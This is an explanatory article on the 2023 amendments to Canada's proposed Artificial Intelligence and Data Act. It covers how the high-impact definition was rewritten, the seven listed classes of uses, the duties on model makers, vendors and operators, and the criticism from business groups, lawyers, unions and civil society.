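# Canada's proposed list of high-impact AI systems: the 2023 amendments to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

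## How the definition of a high-impact system came to be rewritten

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian federal law on the development, sale and operation of AI systems. François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, introduced it in the House of Commons on 16 June 2022 as Part 3 of Bill C-27. It would have been Canada's first national statute on AI, but it died in January 2025 while still in committee. Most of its duties applied only to "high-impact" systems, and the bill as introduced did not specify which systems those were. In November 2023 the government proposed counting a system as high-impact if one of its intended uses fell within any of seven classes, including hiring, health care and policing.

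AIDA was part of Bill C-27, which also contained a much longer privacy reform. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a guide for parliamentarians, describes the bill's three acts: the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, an act creating a tribunal to go with it, and AIDA. The first two revived, with changes, a bill that had died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021, while AIDA was new.

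AIDA governed AI in international and interprovincial trade and commerce, so it dealt mainly with private companies. It exempted federal government institutions, along with products and services under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies.

### The 2022 text and the companion document

*Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) merges the original bill with the later amendments so that readers can see what changed. The original bill defined a high-impact system only as one that met the criteria for a high-impact system, which were to be set later in regulations.

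Section 7 required anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran an AI system in the course of interprovincial or international trade to assess whether it was high-impact, and section 10 required them to record their reasons. Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), a law firm, called this assessment the threshold for most of the act's obligations. A company that concluded its system was high-impact had to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of "harm" or "biased output" (section 8) and monitor whether its measures worked (section 9). Harm meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. Biased output meant output that treats people adversely, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex. No company could carry out the section 7 assessment until the regulations existed.

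In March 2023 the department behind the bill, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), published a companion document to explain what it had in mind. As Thompson (2023) summarised it in *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*, seven factors would feed into the criteria:

- evidence of a risk to health and safety, or of an adverse effect on human rights, from intended uses or unintended consequences
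- the severity of the potential harms
- the scale of use
- the nature of any harms that had already happened
- how far people could, in practice or in law, opt out of the system
- imbalances of economic or social circumstances, or the age of the people affected
- how well another law already regulated the risk

The document also named four kinds of system that interested the government: systems that screen people for access to services, biometric systems that make predictions about people, systems that recommend online content, and systems that make health and safety decisions from sensor data. Thompson, a privacy lawyer, found the scope of several of these unclear. The content category could include song and film recommendations, for instance, and the bill did not define "biometric". The sensor category could include self-driving vehicles, which no class in the later list mentions.

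None of this had legal force. ISED planned for the first binding rules to take effect two years after the bill passed: six months of consultation on the regulations, a year of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft, and three more months before the rules came into force.

### From an outline to a text, September to November 2023

The House approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023, in votes of 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, according to the Parliament of Canada's page on the *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022). The bill went to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, which opened its hearings on 26 September with Champagne as the witness. He said the government was ready to amend both the privacy act and AIDA and named the areas it would change, but he brought no wording. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #86 for Industry, Science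 and Technology*, the chair, Joël Lightbound, observed that amendments usually arrive at clause-by-clause consideration, the late stage at which a committee votes on a bill's text. Under questioning, Champagne promised an outline of the amendments, perhaps in a letter.

That did not satisfy the opposition. On 28 September its members stopped the hearing just after the federal Privacy Commissioner's opening remarks and passed a motion demanding the text of the amendments within a week, as Tech Newsday reported in *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023). They had a point, since without it witnesses would be commenting on provisions that the government already meant to replace.

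The reply of 3 October was still an outline, though a detailed one. In it, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) set out the seven classes in nearly their final wording, gave the core of the new definition, and proposed removing section 7. For the rest of AIDA, the Minister mostly summarized duties and explained that officials were still drafting the amendments with the Department of Justice.

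On 17 October, with ISED officials before the committee, the Conservative member Rick Perkins raised the missing texts again. According to the House of Commons transcript, the mover of the motion said members could treat the minister's failure to produce the documents as a breach of parliamentary privilege, but offered a compromise instead. The committee asked for the full privacy amendments and agreed to wait for the AIDA ones until its hearings turned to AIDA.

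On 28 November, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent the committee the full motions as Annex A and an explanatory guide, which has no legal force, as Annex B. According to the covering letter, the most consistent feedback on the bill was a request for more clarity. By that date the committee had held ten meetings on the bill.

The final text, in November, added two duties that were not in the October outline. It required model makers to prepare a model card, a document describing the model for those who build on it, and it required operators to collect feedback from users. It also narrowed the duty to report serious incidents. Under the outline, operators would have reported them to both the system's developer and the AI and Data Commissioner, the ISED official who would have enforced the act, but the final text required them to report only to the Commissioner.

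### The new definition, phrase by phrase

The amendment proposed by the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry would define an AI system as high-impact if "at least one of the intended uses" of the system "may reasonably be concluded" to belong to a class in the schedule, the list at the end of the act.

Whether a system is high-impact depends on its *intended uses*. The size of the model, the technique behind it and its record of causing harm do not affect the classification, and neither do unintended uses, even predictable ones. Once a system is classified as high-impact, its vendor must assess the effects of any reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse, as well as the intended one.

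AIDA did not define "intended use", and the clause leaves open whose intention counts. This matters a good deal when a manager decides to sort applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, but hardly at all when the product was built for hiring. Annex B addresses the question only from the provider's side. The government expected providers of general-purpose systems to take steps against high-impact uses, and a provider that intended such a use would have to meet the high-impact duties as well as the separate duties for general-purpose systems.

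The phrase *at least one* means that a single listed use is enough. Personnel software that schedules shifts, answers questions about leave and screens job applicants is high-impact because of the screening, even if screening is only a small part of the product.

The phrase *may reasonably be concluded* sets an objective standard, so a vendor could not avoid the definition by calling a hiring product "workflow analytics" if its features and sales material pointed to hiring. No court had the chance to interpret the phrase, but "may" also seems to set a fairly low bar. On a natural reading, the conclusion must be reasonable but need not be the only reasonable one.

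The *schedule* would be part of the act itself, so the initial list would no longer have to wait for regulations. Cabinet could still add, change or delete classes by regulation, after considering certain factors. Several of these came from the 2023 companion document, including the severity of the effects, the circumstances of the people affected and whether another law already regulated the risks adequately. The possibility of opting out was no longer a named factor. The larger change was that cabinet would weigh the factors when revising the list, whereas in the companion document they helped determine whether a system was high-impact. A company with a harmless product in a listed class therefore could not use them to argue that the product should be excluded. Annex B instead offered proportionality, with only minimal mitigation needed for a low-risk use within a class.

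### What was left of self-assessment

Deleting section 7 removed the general duty to assess every AI system and record the reasons, but a company would still have to compare its product with the schedule and decide whether the duties applied.

A new section 14 let the Commissioner order a company to hand over its own assessment of whether a system was high-impact and, if so, in which class, along with any relevant information. The Commissioner then had to state in writing whether they agreed with the assessment and give reasons.

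Section 14 does not make the Commissioner's disagreement binding, but other powers would have given it force. A Commissioner with reasonable grounds to believe that a company was breaching its duties could have audited it, entered its premises and tested its systems. The minister could have ordered the company to comply or, where compliance was impossible, to stop. Companies would therefore still have classified their own systems first, but they would have used a published list, and the Commissioner could have checked the result.

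### A résumé-ranking tool under sections 9 to 11

The 2022 text placed its duties on whoever was "responsible" for a system, a term that covered everyone from designer to operator. The amendments divided the duties by role. For example, one company might train a model, a second might use it to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, then sell that tool across Canada, and a retailer with shops in several provinces might run it. The tool would be high-impact because Annex B lists ranking applicants as an example of the employment class.

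**The model's maker** comes under section 9. Before first supplying the model for use in a high-impact system, it must have measures in place for the data that went into the model, and to identify, assess and mitigate the risk of biased output. For example, it would have to check whether a model trained on a decade of past hiring decisions had learned to mark down gaps in employment, which would fall harder on women. The maker also prepares the model card, passes it to the vendor and keeps records. Bias is the only kind of harm section 9 covers, and other kinds are left to the companies further along the supply chain.

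**The vendor** has the longest list of duties, set out in section 10, and must complete them before the product first goes on the market. It first assesses the impact of foreseeable uses as well as the intended one, since an employer might well use a ranking tool to choose which existing staff to lay off. The vendor then sets up measures against the risks it has found and tests whether those measures work. It builds in the features for human oversight that regulations require, checks that the product performs reliably even in unusual conditions, and writes a manual for the employer. If the model's maker never met section 9, perhaps because the vendor trained the model itself, the vendor must ensure that the model meets those standards.

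Later changes can require a product to go through section 10 again. For example, if the vendor adds a feature that scores applicants' facial expressions in video interviews, that use could fall within the biometric class, and section 10.2 would then treat the altered product as a distinct system.

**The employer** has duties under section 11 for as long as it runs the tool. It must take its own measures against harm and bias, test them, have people oversee the tool's operation and give users a way to comment on the tool's performance. It must also publish, on a public website, a plain-language description of how it uses the tool, what kinds of output the tool generates and what it has done about the risks. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that the vendor skipped a step required by section 10, it must make sure that the step gets done.

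If the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect that the tool has caused serious harm, or that its safeguards against serious harm are failing, it must investigate. If the suspicion proves right, the employer must shut the tool down until better safeguards are in place, report to the Commissioner, and notify the Commissioner when it restarts the tool. Annex B extends this to near misses and gives death and bodily injury as examples of serious harm.

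The duty to shut down a system and report refers only to serious harm, which fits a hospital triage system better than a résumé ranker. Hiring tools usually fail by discriminating, and AIDA treated biased output and harm separately. An employer that found its tool rejecting disabled applicants would have to improve its measures against bias. It would also have to shut down the tool and report if the lost jobs amounted to serious economic or psychological harm, but the text does not settle whether they would.

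Much else in the three sections also depended on regulations that nobody had written yet. Impact assessments, mitigation measures and human oversight all had to be "in accordance with the regulations", which would also set the date by which systems already on the market had to comply. The three companies would have known from the amendments that they were covered, and roughly what for, but not the details.

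### The end of the bill

The committee returned to Bill C-27 in April 2024 with ISED officials present, and by 29 May it was midway through clause-by-clause consideration, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. It last met on the bill on 19, 23 and 26 September.

The committee probably never voted on the AIDA amendments. The Parliament of Canada page lists no such vote, but this is weak evidence because the page leaves out committee votes. The order of the bill is better evidence, since committees normally take clauses in order and AIDA was clause 39 of 40, behind the entire privacy act in clause 2. The committee had not finished its work on the bill when prorogation, the formal closing of a parliamentary session, ended the bill on 6 January 2025.

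## The seven classes and the government's case for them

The schedule that the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry proposed in November 2023 lists all seven classes in about 300 words. Each class covers an activity in which people use AI, such as hiring or policing. According to openparliament.ca, a lawyer told the committee that the amendments were really about "a system used in a high-impact context".

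In Annex B, the government tied employment and services (classes 1 and 2) to equality rights, online content (class 4) to cumulative effects on society, and health care and emergency services (class 5) to health and safety. For biometrics (class 3), it raised concerns about privacy, bias and psychological harm. For courts and police (classes 6 and 7), it pointed to the power these bodies hold over individuals.

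### Employment and services

Class 1 covers AI used "in matters relating to determinations in respect of employment". The schedule gives nine examples: recruitment, referral, hiring, remuneration, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer and termination. The word "including" leaves the list open, and the class has no exclusions. The phrase "in matters relating to" means that the software does not have to make the decision itself. One of the government's examples in Annex B was choosing whom to show a job advertisement. An advertising tool that does this would be high-impact even though it never handles an application.

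Class 2 covers decisions about whether to provide a service to an individual, what type of service to provide or at what cost, and which individuals to serve first. A bank's loan-approval model is a clear example. Champagne named loans, insurance policies and admission to an institution as decisions that algorithms should not bias, in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023) for 26 September. This class has no exclusions either, and it is not limited to important services, so it would cover a gym's personalized membership fees as well as a mortgage. It covers only services to individuals, so a model that assesses companies for business loans appears to be outside it, as does one that sets the price of shoes.

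The government gave the same reason for both classes. In Annex B, it called the right to equality and freedom from discrimination the cornerstone of AIDA and argued that employers and service providers both had a long record of discriminating. A model that learns from past decisions can repeat any discrimination in them. The example for services was "red-lining", or withholding a service from people because of their neighbourhood. A lender's model can do this without any data on race if it has postal codes.

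Canada already had laws against discrimination, and the Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* had explained in March 2023 why they were not enough. Human rights commissions can provide redress, but people whom a biased system turns down see only their own rejection and may never learn that bias was the reason. Finding the pattern requires testing the system on many applicants, which usually only the vendor or the company running it can do. AIDA would therefore have made those companies look for bias before anyone complained. This is probably the strongest part of the government's case, and it holds even if the software is no more biased than the managers it replaces.

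The government counted only some unequal results as bias. The companion document gives the example of income, which often correlates with race and gender but is also relevant to whether a person can repay a loan. A lender could use income to judge ability to repay, but could not use a system that treated proxies for race or gender as signs of creditworthiness or that amplified the underlying correlation. A vendor would have had to ask why a model produced a gap between groups, as well as how large the gap was.

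### Biometric systems

Class 3 covers AI that processes biometric information to identify an individual or to assess an individual's behaviour or state of mind. It would include a shop's facial recognition system that compares visitors with photographs of suspected shoplifters, and software that infers a driver's mood from their face.

The exclusion covers systems that process biometric information "with the individual's consent to authenticate their identity". Authentication means checking that people are who they say they are, as when a customer unlocks a banking app with a fingerprint. The exclusion applies only to identification, so software that rates a job applicant's confidence in a video interview is still high-impact even if the applicant consents, because it assesses a state of mind.

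The October outline was slightly wider on this second purpose. It covered biometric processing in matters relating to "an individual's behaviour or state of mind", as quoted by the technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*. The November text added the words "the assessment of", so it covers only systems that judge the behaviour or mental state in some way.

The government was concerned first that people usually cannot change their biometric information. It also argued in Annex B that AI makes it possible to process such information at scale, that biometric systems have developed racial and gender biases, and that the data can indirectly reveal a disability. Poorly validated inferences about behaviour or state of mind could cause psychological harm or interfere with human rights. The government also listed privacy as a concern, but AIDA's definition of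 harm did not include loss of privacy as such, which the privacy act in the same bill would have covered.

### Online content

Class 4 covers AI used to moderate content or prioritize its presentation on an "online communications platform", including a search engine or social media service. A model that removes posts for hate speech and one that orders a user's feed would both be high-impact. In Annex B, the government said its concern was large platforms, but the class has no exclusions or size threshold, so it would also cover an automated filter on a small forum.

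The case for this class differed from the others because the government conceded that bias in these systems might not immediately affect anyone's health, well-being or livelihood. It argued that small decisions, repeated across millions of posts, together influence what people see and whether they can express themselves. According to Annex B, language models used in moderation can be biased against minorities whose speech has characteristic variations, and systems that miss context can treat people describing violence they suffered like the people who commit it. The government also warned that ranking can create feedback loops that could harm users psychologically, especially children.

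These examples fit AIDA's duties better than the general argument does. A vendor would have had to assess "adverse impacts", a broad term, but would have had to mitigate only the risks of biased output and harm. Harm meant injury or loss to an individual. Removing posts in one dialect more often could count as biased output if it disadvantaged an ethnic group. A feed that made public debate worse without discriminating or harming any individual would have been in a listed class, but the act would not have required the company to correct that effect.

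Class 4 is less clear about entertainment recommendations. Champagne told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that AIDA would not regulate systems that decide what music or films people might enjoy. That may be true of a film-streaming service, which does not look much like a communications platform. But a social media service that recommends music videos is clearly a platform prioritizing content, and nothing in class 4 exempts it.

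### Health care and emergency services

Class 5 covers AI used "in matters relating to health care or emergency services". The government said in Annex B that it had aimed at the systems with the greatest potential impact on health, including mental health, and that both health care and emergency services carry a risk of discrimination. It named systems that triage patients in an emergency ward and systems that give health advice directly to the public over the internet.

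Class 5 excludes medical devices by leaving out any use in relation to humans that falls under paragraphs (a) to (e) of the definition of "device" in the Food and Drugs Act. Those paragraphs cover purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, diagnosing pregnancy and preventing conception. The exclusion specifies humans because the definition also covers animals. The government's reason for excluding medical devices was that Health Canada, the federal health department, already assessed them before sale and monitored them afterwards. An AI product sold to find tumours in scans would therefore stay under Health Canada's rules.

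The government described the exclusion as one for systems that are medical devices, but the schedule excludes certain uses. The result is usually the same, since a product sold for diagnosis will normally be a device. It is less clear for online health advice, which the government gave as an example of what class 5 was for. The more closely a symptom checker's purpose resembles diagnosis, the stronger the argument that the class does not cover it.

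The list largely omits safety outside health care and emergency services. The government may have left out self-driving vehicles because another law covered them. In the companion document, it had named the Motor Vehicle Safety Act among the laws that already applied to AI.

### Courts and police

Class 6 covers AI that a court or an administrative body, such as a landlord and tenant tribunal, uses in making a decision about an individual who is a party to the case. The government's example in Annex B was software that estimates the risk that a person will reoffend, since such systems have perpetuated biases in historical data. It argued that courts and tribunals have coercive powers over people's freedom, rights and livelihoods, and that badly managed AI could also damage the rule of law and access to justice. The class has no express exclusions, but its wording leaves out research software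 that a party's lawyer uses, as well as decisions about companies.

Class 7 covers AI used to assist a peace officer in exercising "law enforcement powers, duties and functions". It uses the Criminal Code definition of peace officer, which includes police, prison guards, customs officers and bailiffs, among others. Sookman thought the class could be very broad, and compared it with American rules on tools that use past crime data to predict "hot spots". Such a tool would clearly fall within Class 7. The government was concerned about the effect of policing on individuals and communities, and wanted suppliers to check these systems for bias, analyse the impacts of their use and give officers detailed information on how to use them properly. This class has no exclusion either.

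The list names courts and peace officers even though AIDA did not regulate how governments used AI. According to Annex B, this is because private companies develop, and often run, many of the systems that public bodies use. AIDA would apply to a high-impact system that a company made available in international or interprovincial trade for police, courts or health authorities. If an Ontario company sold a risk-assessment tool to courts in other provinces, it would have to meet the vendor's duties before the sale. If it also ran the tool for them in the course of such trade, it would have the operator's duties too, but the judge who read the score would have no duties under AIDA.

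Classes 6 and 7 bring certain products within AIDA, but they do not remove the act's exemption for federal institutions or its requirement of a link to interprovincial or international trade. *ISED Minister Publishes Letter on Amendments to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, a 2023 bulletin by the law firm Cassels, goes a little too far in describing the two classes as an exception to the rule that AIDA did not regulate government use.

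The government said it left out public bodies themselves because the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms already held them to stricter human rights obligations than private companies, and because federal institutions had their own AI rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before they put an automated decision system into production. The assessment determines which further requirements apply.

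The Directive covers only some government uses of AI. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), it applies to systems that fully or partly automate an administrative decision and that departments developed or bought after April 2020. The current web version of the guide describes an administrative decision as one that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* include eligibility for benefits, entry to Canada and hiring into the public service.

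The Directive covers federal departments, but provinces and municipalities run most of Canada's courts and police forces. Under the amendments, a city police force that bought a crime-forecasting tool from a national vendor would have received a product that met AIDA's standards, but neither AIDA nor the Directive would have governed how officers used it. If the force had built the tool itself, there would have been no vendor to regulate. The Charter would have applied in both cases, but people generally invoke it after something has gone wrong, while AIDA's duties were meant to prevent harm.

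### Why the government chose a schedule

In Annex B, the government presented the schedule as a way to give businesses an initial list they could plan around while letting cabinet revise it as the technology changed. It cited the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act and the Hazardous Products Act as statutes that use schedules in the same way. A general test for "high-impact" would have left companies unsure whether they were covered, which was the main complaint about the 2022 text. A fixed list that only Parliament could change would have been clear but slow to update.

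Champagne had argued for flexibility at the September hearing of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. He said that more prescriptive laws risked becoming obsolete within about five years, and that Parliament probably had a chance to update such laws only once a decade. His main example was ChatGPT, which had appeared after he introduced the bill. He also said that Canada's existing private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), had lasted more than 20 years because it rested on principles. When the Bloc Québécois member Sébastien Lemire asked whether AIDA had an automatic review clause, Champagne said that, to his knowledge, it did not, and gave the flexible framework as the reason.

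The comparison with PIPEDA is looser than he made it sound. Regulators can apply a broad privacy principle to a new technology without amending anything, but a list of uses covers a new kind of use only if it fits an existing class or someone adds it. The schedule would have stayed current only if cabinet kept revising it, and no review clause required cabinet to look at it again. Still, Rick Perkins, the Conservative member pressing for the missing texts, acknowledged to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology on 17 October that regulations could change a schedule more flexibly. He objected that the committee had not seen the legal wording that would make this work.

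### Section 36.1 and its four factors

That wording came in section 36.1. It let the Governor in Council, which in practice means the federal cabinet, add, vary or delete a class or subclass of uses by regulation. Before doing so, cabinet had to take four factors into account:

- the risk of adverse impacts on the economy or any other aspect of Canadian society, and on individuals, including their health, their safety and their rights under international human rights treaties that Canada has joined
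- the severity and extent of those impacts
- the social and economic circumstances of the people who might experience them
- whether another federal or provincial act already regulates the uses adequately

The October outline had no such factors, as Sookman had complained earlier in November. The final text gave cabinet factors to consider but did not rank them or set a threshold, so cabinet could have listed a use without first finding it dangerous. The same factors applied to deletions, so cabinet would have had to consider who might be hurt before removing, for example, policing from the list.

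The fourth factor was the government's answer to fears of overlapping rules. In Annex B, the government compared it to section 93(4) of the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, but that section is stricter. It bars cabinet from regulating an aspect of a toxic substance if cabinet believes that another federal act already provides sufficient protection. Section 36.1 would have let cabinet list a use even after concluding that existing law was adequate.

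It is also unclear how much overlap with other laws would have kept a use off the list. Fasken's *Bill C-27*, a law firm's bulletin on the amendments, pointed out that the government had listed all of the first seven classes even though it admitted that other laws already covered them to some degree. The government's position was that AIDA would fill gaps in those laws without duplicating their requirements. Its treatment of medical devices suggests that by adequate regulation it meant a regime that checks the product itself before and after sale. Privacy and human rights laws mostly do not work that way, which would explain why the government did not think they were enough.

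### Would the duties scale with risk?

The classes are broad enough to include some fairly harmless products. Software that suggests training courses to employees is in the same class as software that chooses whom to dismiss. The government answered in Annex B that the duties would "scale in proportion to the risks", so that a low-risk use would need only minimal mitigation. It also expected different regulations for different classes, such as law enforcement and health care.

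Three provisions each partly support this claim. Section 12 required companies that supplied or ran high-impact systems to keep a written accountability framework covering staff roles, training, and policies on risk and data. Under section 12(6), a company preparing its framework had to consider the nature and size of its business and the risks of its system. A small company with a low-risk product could therefore have written a simpler framework, but the subsection did not apply to its other duties.

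Section 33(3) required the AI and Data Commissioner to consider the variety of companies under the act, including the nature and size of their businesses, when administering and enforcing it. This would have helped small companies, but the subsection did not mention risk, and a small company can sell a dangerous product. Section 37.1 came closest to what the government had promised, because it allowed regulations to distinguish among categories of AI systems. Cabinet could have used it to set light requirements for systems that suggest training and heavy ones for systems used in dismissals, but the section did not require this.

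The duties in sections 9 to 11 would have been somewhat lighter for a company with few risks, since it would have had little to mitigate. But the vendor of the training software would still have had to write a manual and keep records, however harmless the product. The amount of work would have depended on the regulations, and the Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) pointed out that Annex B placed no limit on what those could require.

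## What business groups, lawyers and civil society objected to

Business groups wanted a shorter list, while unions, civil liberties groups and AI safety advocates mostly wanted the act to cover more. Both sides asked for more hearings and for an AI and Data Commissioner who worked outside the industry department.

### The Chamber of Commerce's narrower classes

The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) wrote to the committee on 23 November 2023, five days before the minister sent the full text, so it was responding to the October outline. It called the proposals a step forward but argued that they would cover many low-risk systems, and asked for changes to four classes.

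In class 1 (employment), it wanted to cover only decisions that no human reviews and that have a "material legal or other similarly significant effect". The second condition is more persuasive because it would separate software that suggests a training course from software that picks people to dismiss. The human review condition is weaker because if a tool ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the vendor can say that a human makes the decision, even though nobody has looked at the other 480. In Annex B, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) named the ranking of applicants as a source of bias. The amendments also made human oversight a duty for listed systems, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a reason to leave a system off the list.

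The Chamber objected that "services" in class 2 could mean home maintenance or entertainment as easily as legal services. A company that uses AI to decide which customer gets a plumber first would be in the same class as a bank that uses AI to refuse mortgages. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but the Chamber proposed limiting the class to government services. That would have excluded the bank too, along with red-lining by private lenders, which was the government's own example for this class.

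The Canadian Chamber of Commerce repeated this request in March 2024. In the same brief, it proposed a different definition of high-impact, based on uses with a material or legal effect on housing, employment, credit, education, health care, criminal justice or insurance. The two requests are inconsistent, because credit and insurance are mainly private services. The second is better because it would exclude plumbers while still covering banks.

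For class 3 (biometrics), the October outline referred to a person's "behaviour", and the Chamber wanted this part of the class to cover only systems that identify emotional states. It gave the example of a virtual reality headset or smartwatch that tracks a user's hands so that the user can select things by gesture, since moving one's hands is arguably behaviour. It made the same point about a camera that reads mouth movements to animate an avatar.

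The word "assessment", added in November, partly addressed this objection, because a watch that registers a pinch as a click does not obviously assess anything. The Chamber's March brief still quoted the October wording and repeated the example. The Chamber's own proposal would have excluded too much, including software that flags a shopper's movements as suspicious without inferring emotions.

### The dispute over online content

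The Chamber wanted to delete class 4. It argued that the other classes covered relatively rare decisions with a direct effect on someone's life, whereas a platform ranks or removes posts constantly and each decision matters little. It added that privacy law already covered personalized content and that no other jurisdiction classed these systems as high-impact. By March it also objected that "online communications platform" could include a company's internal software. An AI tool that helps staff prioritize information about customers might then be high-impact.

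The government justified class 4 by the cumulative effects of these systems, so the frequency that the Chamber cited as a reason to exclude them supported the government's case. The objection about internal software is harder to answer, because the class is not limited to public platforms.

Sookman, the technology lawyer, objected for a different reason. He supported regulating harmful content and considered misinformation one of the greatest risks to democracy, but he thought Parliament should debate the limits on speech in the separate online harms bill the government had already promised. He suspected that class 4 might be an obscure way to regulate online harms through AIDA.

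The bill's text gives this suspicion some support. AIDA's named duties concerned bias and harm to individuals, and none specified which posts a platform had to remove. But section 10 required vendors to take "all measures prescribed by regulation", and section 11 had a similar clause for operators. Cabinet could have used these clauses to impose further duties, although any regulation would still have had to respect the Charter.

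Some civil society groups thought AIDA did too little about online content. In *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (March 2024), Balsillie, Clement and colleagues wanted it to address the spread of misinformation, including effects outside the definitions of harm and biased output. Class 4 was therefore too weak for them, while the Chamber thought it was too broad and Sookman thought it belonged in another law.

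### Did the list need a threshold of harm?

Sookman mainly objected that the government's November text deemed whole classes of systems high-impact without requiring any risk of harm. Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, wanted the definition of a high-impact system to require a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Sookman was right about the text. Under the definition, whether a system is high-impact depends only on whether an intended use falls within a class, and no class mentions harm. The definition of harm has no minimum either, so Sookman thought that even hurt feelings might count as psychological harm. The drafters did make severity a factor in when a company had to stop a system, though not in whether the act covered it. The operator's duty to shut down and report applied only to serious harm, and one of the minister's powers to stop a system required a risk of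 "imminent and serious harm".

It is less clear that leaving out a threshold was a mistake. With one, each company would have had to judge whether its own product was harmful enough to count, which is close to what the 2022 bill had required. In its letter, the Chamber asked for both certainty and a test of "material" effect, but such a test leaves room for argument. A threshold could also defeat the purpose of the duties, because a vendor that believed its hiring tool was harmless would never run the tests that might show otherwise. More exclusions like the one for medical devices would have addressed the plumber's case with fewer drawbacks.

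The government answered concerns about breadth by promising that duties would scale with risk. Sookman and the Chamber replied that this promise appeared in Annex B, which had no legal effect. The Canadian Bankers Association complained that section 37.1, the promise's strongest support in the legislative text, did not explain what "categories" of AI systems meant.

Sookman called the factors in section 36.1 a significant improvement, but he pointed out that they were not conditions and did not limit the regulations for the original seven classes. He and the Chamber both wanted cabinet to weigh the effects on trade and innovation. Section 36.1 mentioned the economy only as something the listed uses of AI might damage, and did not include the cost of regulating those uses among the factors.

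Sookman also wanted principles to guide the regulations. His model was a draft British bill that required any burden on business to be proportionate to its benefits. A similar clause would have put the promise in Annex B into law, and the government would probably have lost little by accepting it.

His claim that the amendments would burden whole communities of researchers and open-source developers is overstated, at least for the duties on model makers. Section 9 applied to models made available in the course of interprovincial or international trade "for incorporation into a high-impact system". A student who posts an image classifier online without intending that use would probably not be covered. His concern is stronger for the separate duties on general-purpose systems, which had no such limit.

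Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had a more specific criticism of class 6 (courts and tribunals). Sookman quotes her as saying that the class "identifies the context rather than the tools as high impact". She suggested that it should instead cover tools used to determine people's "rights, entitlements or status". If a tribunal member uses a general writing assistant to draft a ruling, the tribunal is arguably using AI "in making a determination", even though the assistant's maker never designed it to decide anything. Scassa's wording would cover the assistant only if it helped determine a person's rights, entitlements or status. The intended-use requirement would also protect some vendors, but only if the vendor's intention was the one that counted, which AIDA did not settle.

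### Two complaints about the hearings

On 14 December 2023, 12 organizations and 18 individuals asked the committee to recommend sending AIDA back for public consultation and a substantial redraft. The signatories of BCCLA's *Formal request to send AIDA back for full public consultation and redrafting* (2023) included the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund. They did not want the industry department to lead the consultation alone. They also asked the committee to separate its AIDA hearings from those on privacy and to start the AIDA hearings over.

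The signatories, who took no position on the seven classes, argued that none of the witnesses so far, and none of the more than 40 written briefs, had been able to address the minister's package. It ran to 38 pages and rivalled the original bill in size. For example, on 28 November, the date on the minister's letter, a witness criticized AIDA for having "no criteria" for high-impact systems (House of Commons, 2023), just as the government was supplying some.

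Some critics thought new hearings on the amendments would not have been enough. Scassa said in The Logic's *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa's AI law still needs work* that the changes left "the overall structure and approach baked into the legislation".

The government replied that it had consulted widely and that delay was dangerous. Champagne had told the committee that the government had held more than 300 meetings on the bill. When the committee asked for a list, Champagne (2023) supplied one and said that the amendments reflected the diversity of the people consulted. The Canadian Association of Professional Employees' *Recommendations on Canada's first legislation addressing artificial intelligence* (2024) said that 28 of the meetings involved academics and that most of the others were with industry. In his letter of 28 November, Champagne also warned that failing to act would leave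 AI unregulated for many more years, and he offered to send officials back to explain the amendments.

Balsillie and colleagues said the most troubling failure was the lack of meaningful consultation with First Nations and other Indigenous peoples. They cited the Assembly of First Nations' objection that there had been no nation-to-nation consultation. They also said that neither the bill nor the amendments mentioned Indigenous peoples' right to control their own data.

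Business groups also felt excluded. In its *Recommendation for further AIDA consultations with industry to refine the legislation* (2024), sent on 13 February, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce complained that the committee had limited itself to five hearings on AIDA after the amendments, and that businesses could testify at only one of them, on 7 February. It said small companies in particular had gone unheard. Parts of the letter follow the civil society letter almost word for word, including the line that it was "far more important that we get this legislation right".

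Civil society groups said that industry had dominated the process, objecting mainly to the department's own meetings, where businesses were well represented. The Chamber said that industry had been shut out, but it was objecting to the committee's hearings on the new text, so both complaints could be true. The Chamber wanted more time only for AIDA and thought the privacy parts of the bill were ready to proceed.

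### Uses that the list missed

The Canadian Association of Professional Employees, a union of federal public servants, welcomed class 1 but said that it overlooked harm to workers who use AI or are managed by it. Software that sets the pace of work in a warehouse, for example, might injure people without hiring, promoting or dismissing anyone, so it probably does not make "determinations in respect of employment". Class 1 would clearly cover the software if a manager used its scores to decide whom to dismiss. The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE) added that employers would have no duty to consult workers or their unions before introducing AI.

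According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*, Scassa told the committee in the next Parliament that the classes dealt mainly with uses involving people, although industrial and manufacturing systems can also carry serious risks. For example, a control system that could cause an explosion at a chemical plant would not fit any of the seven classes.

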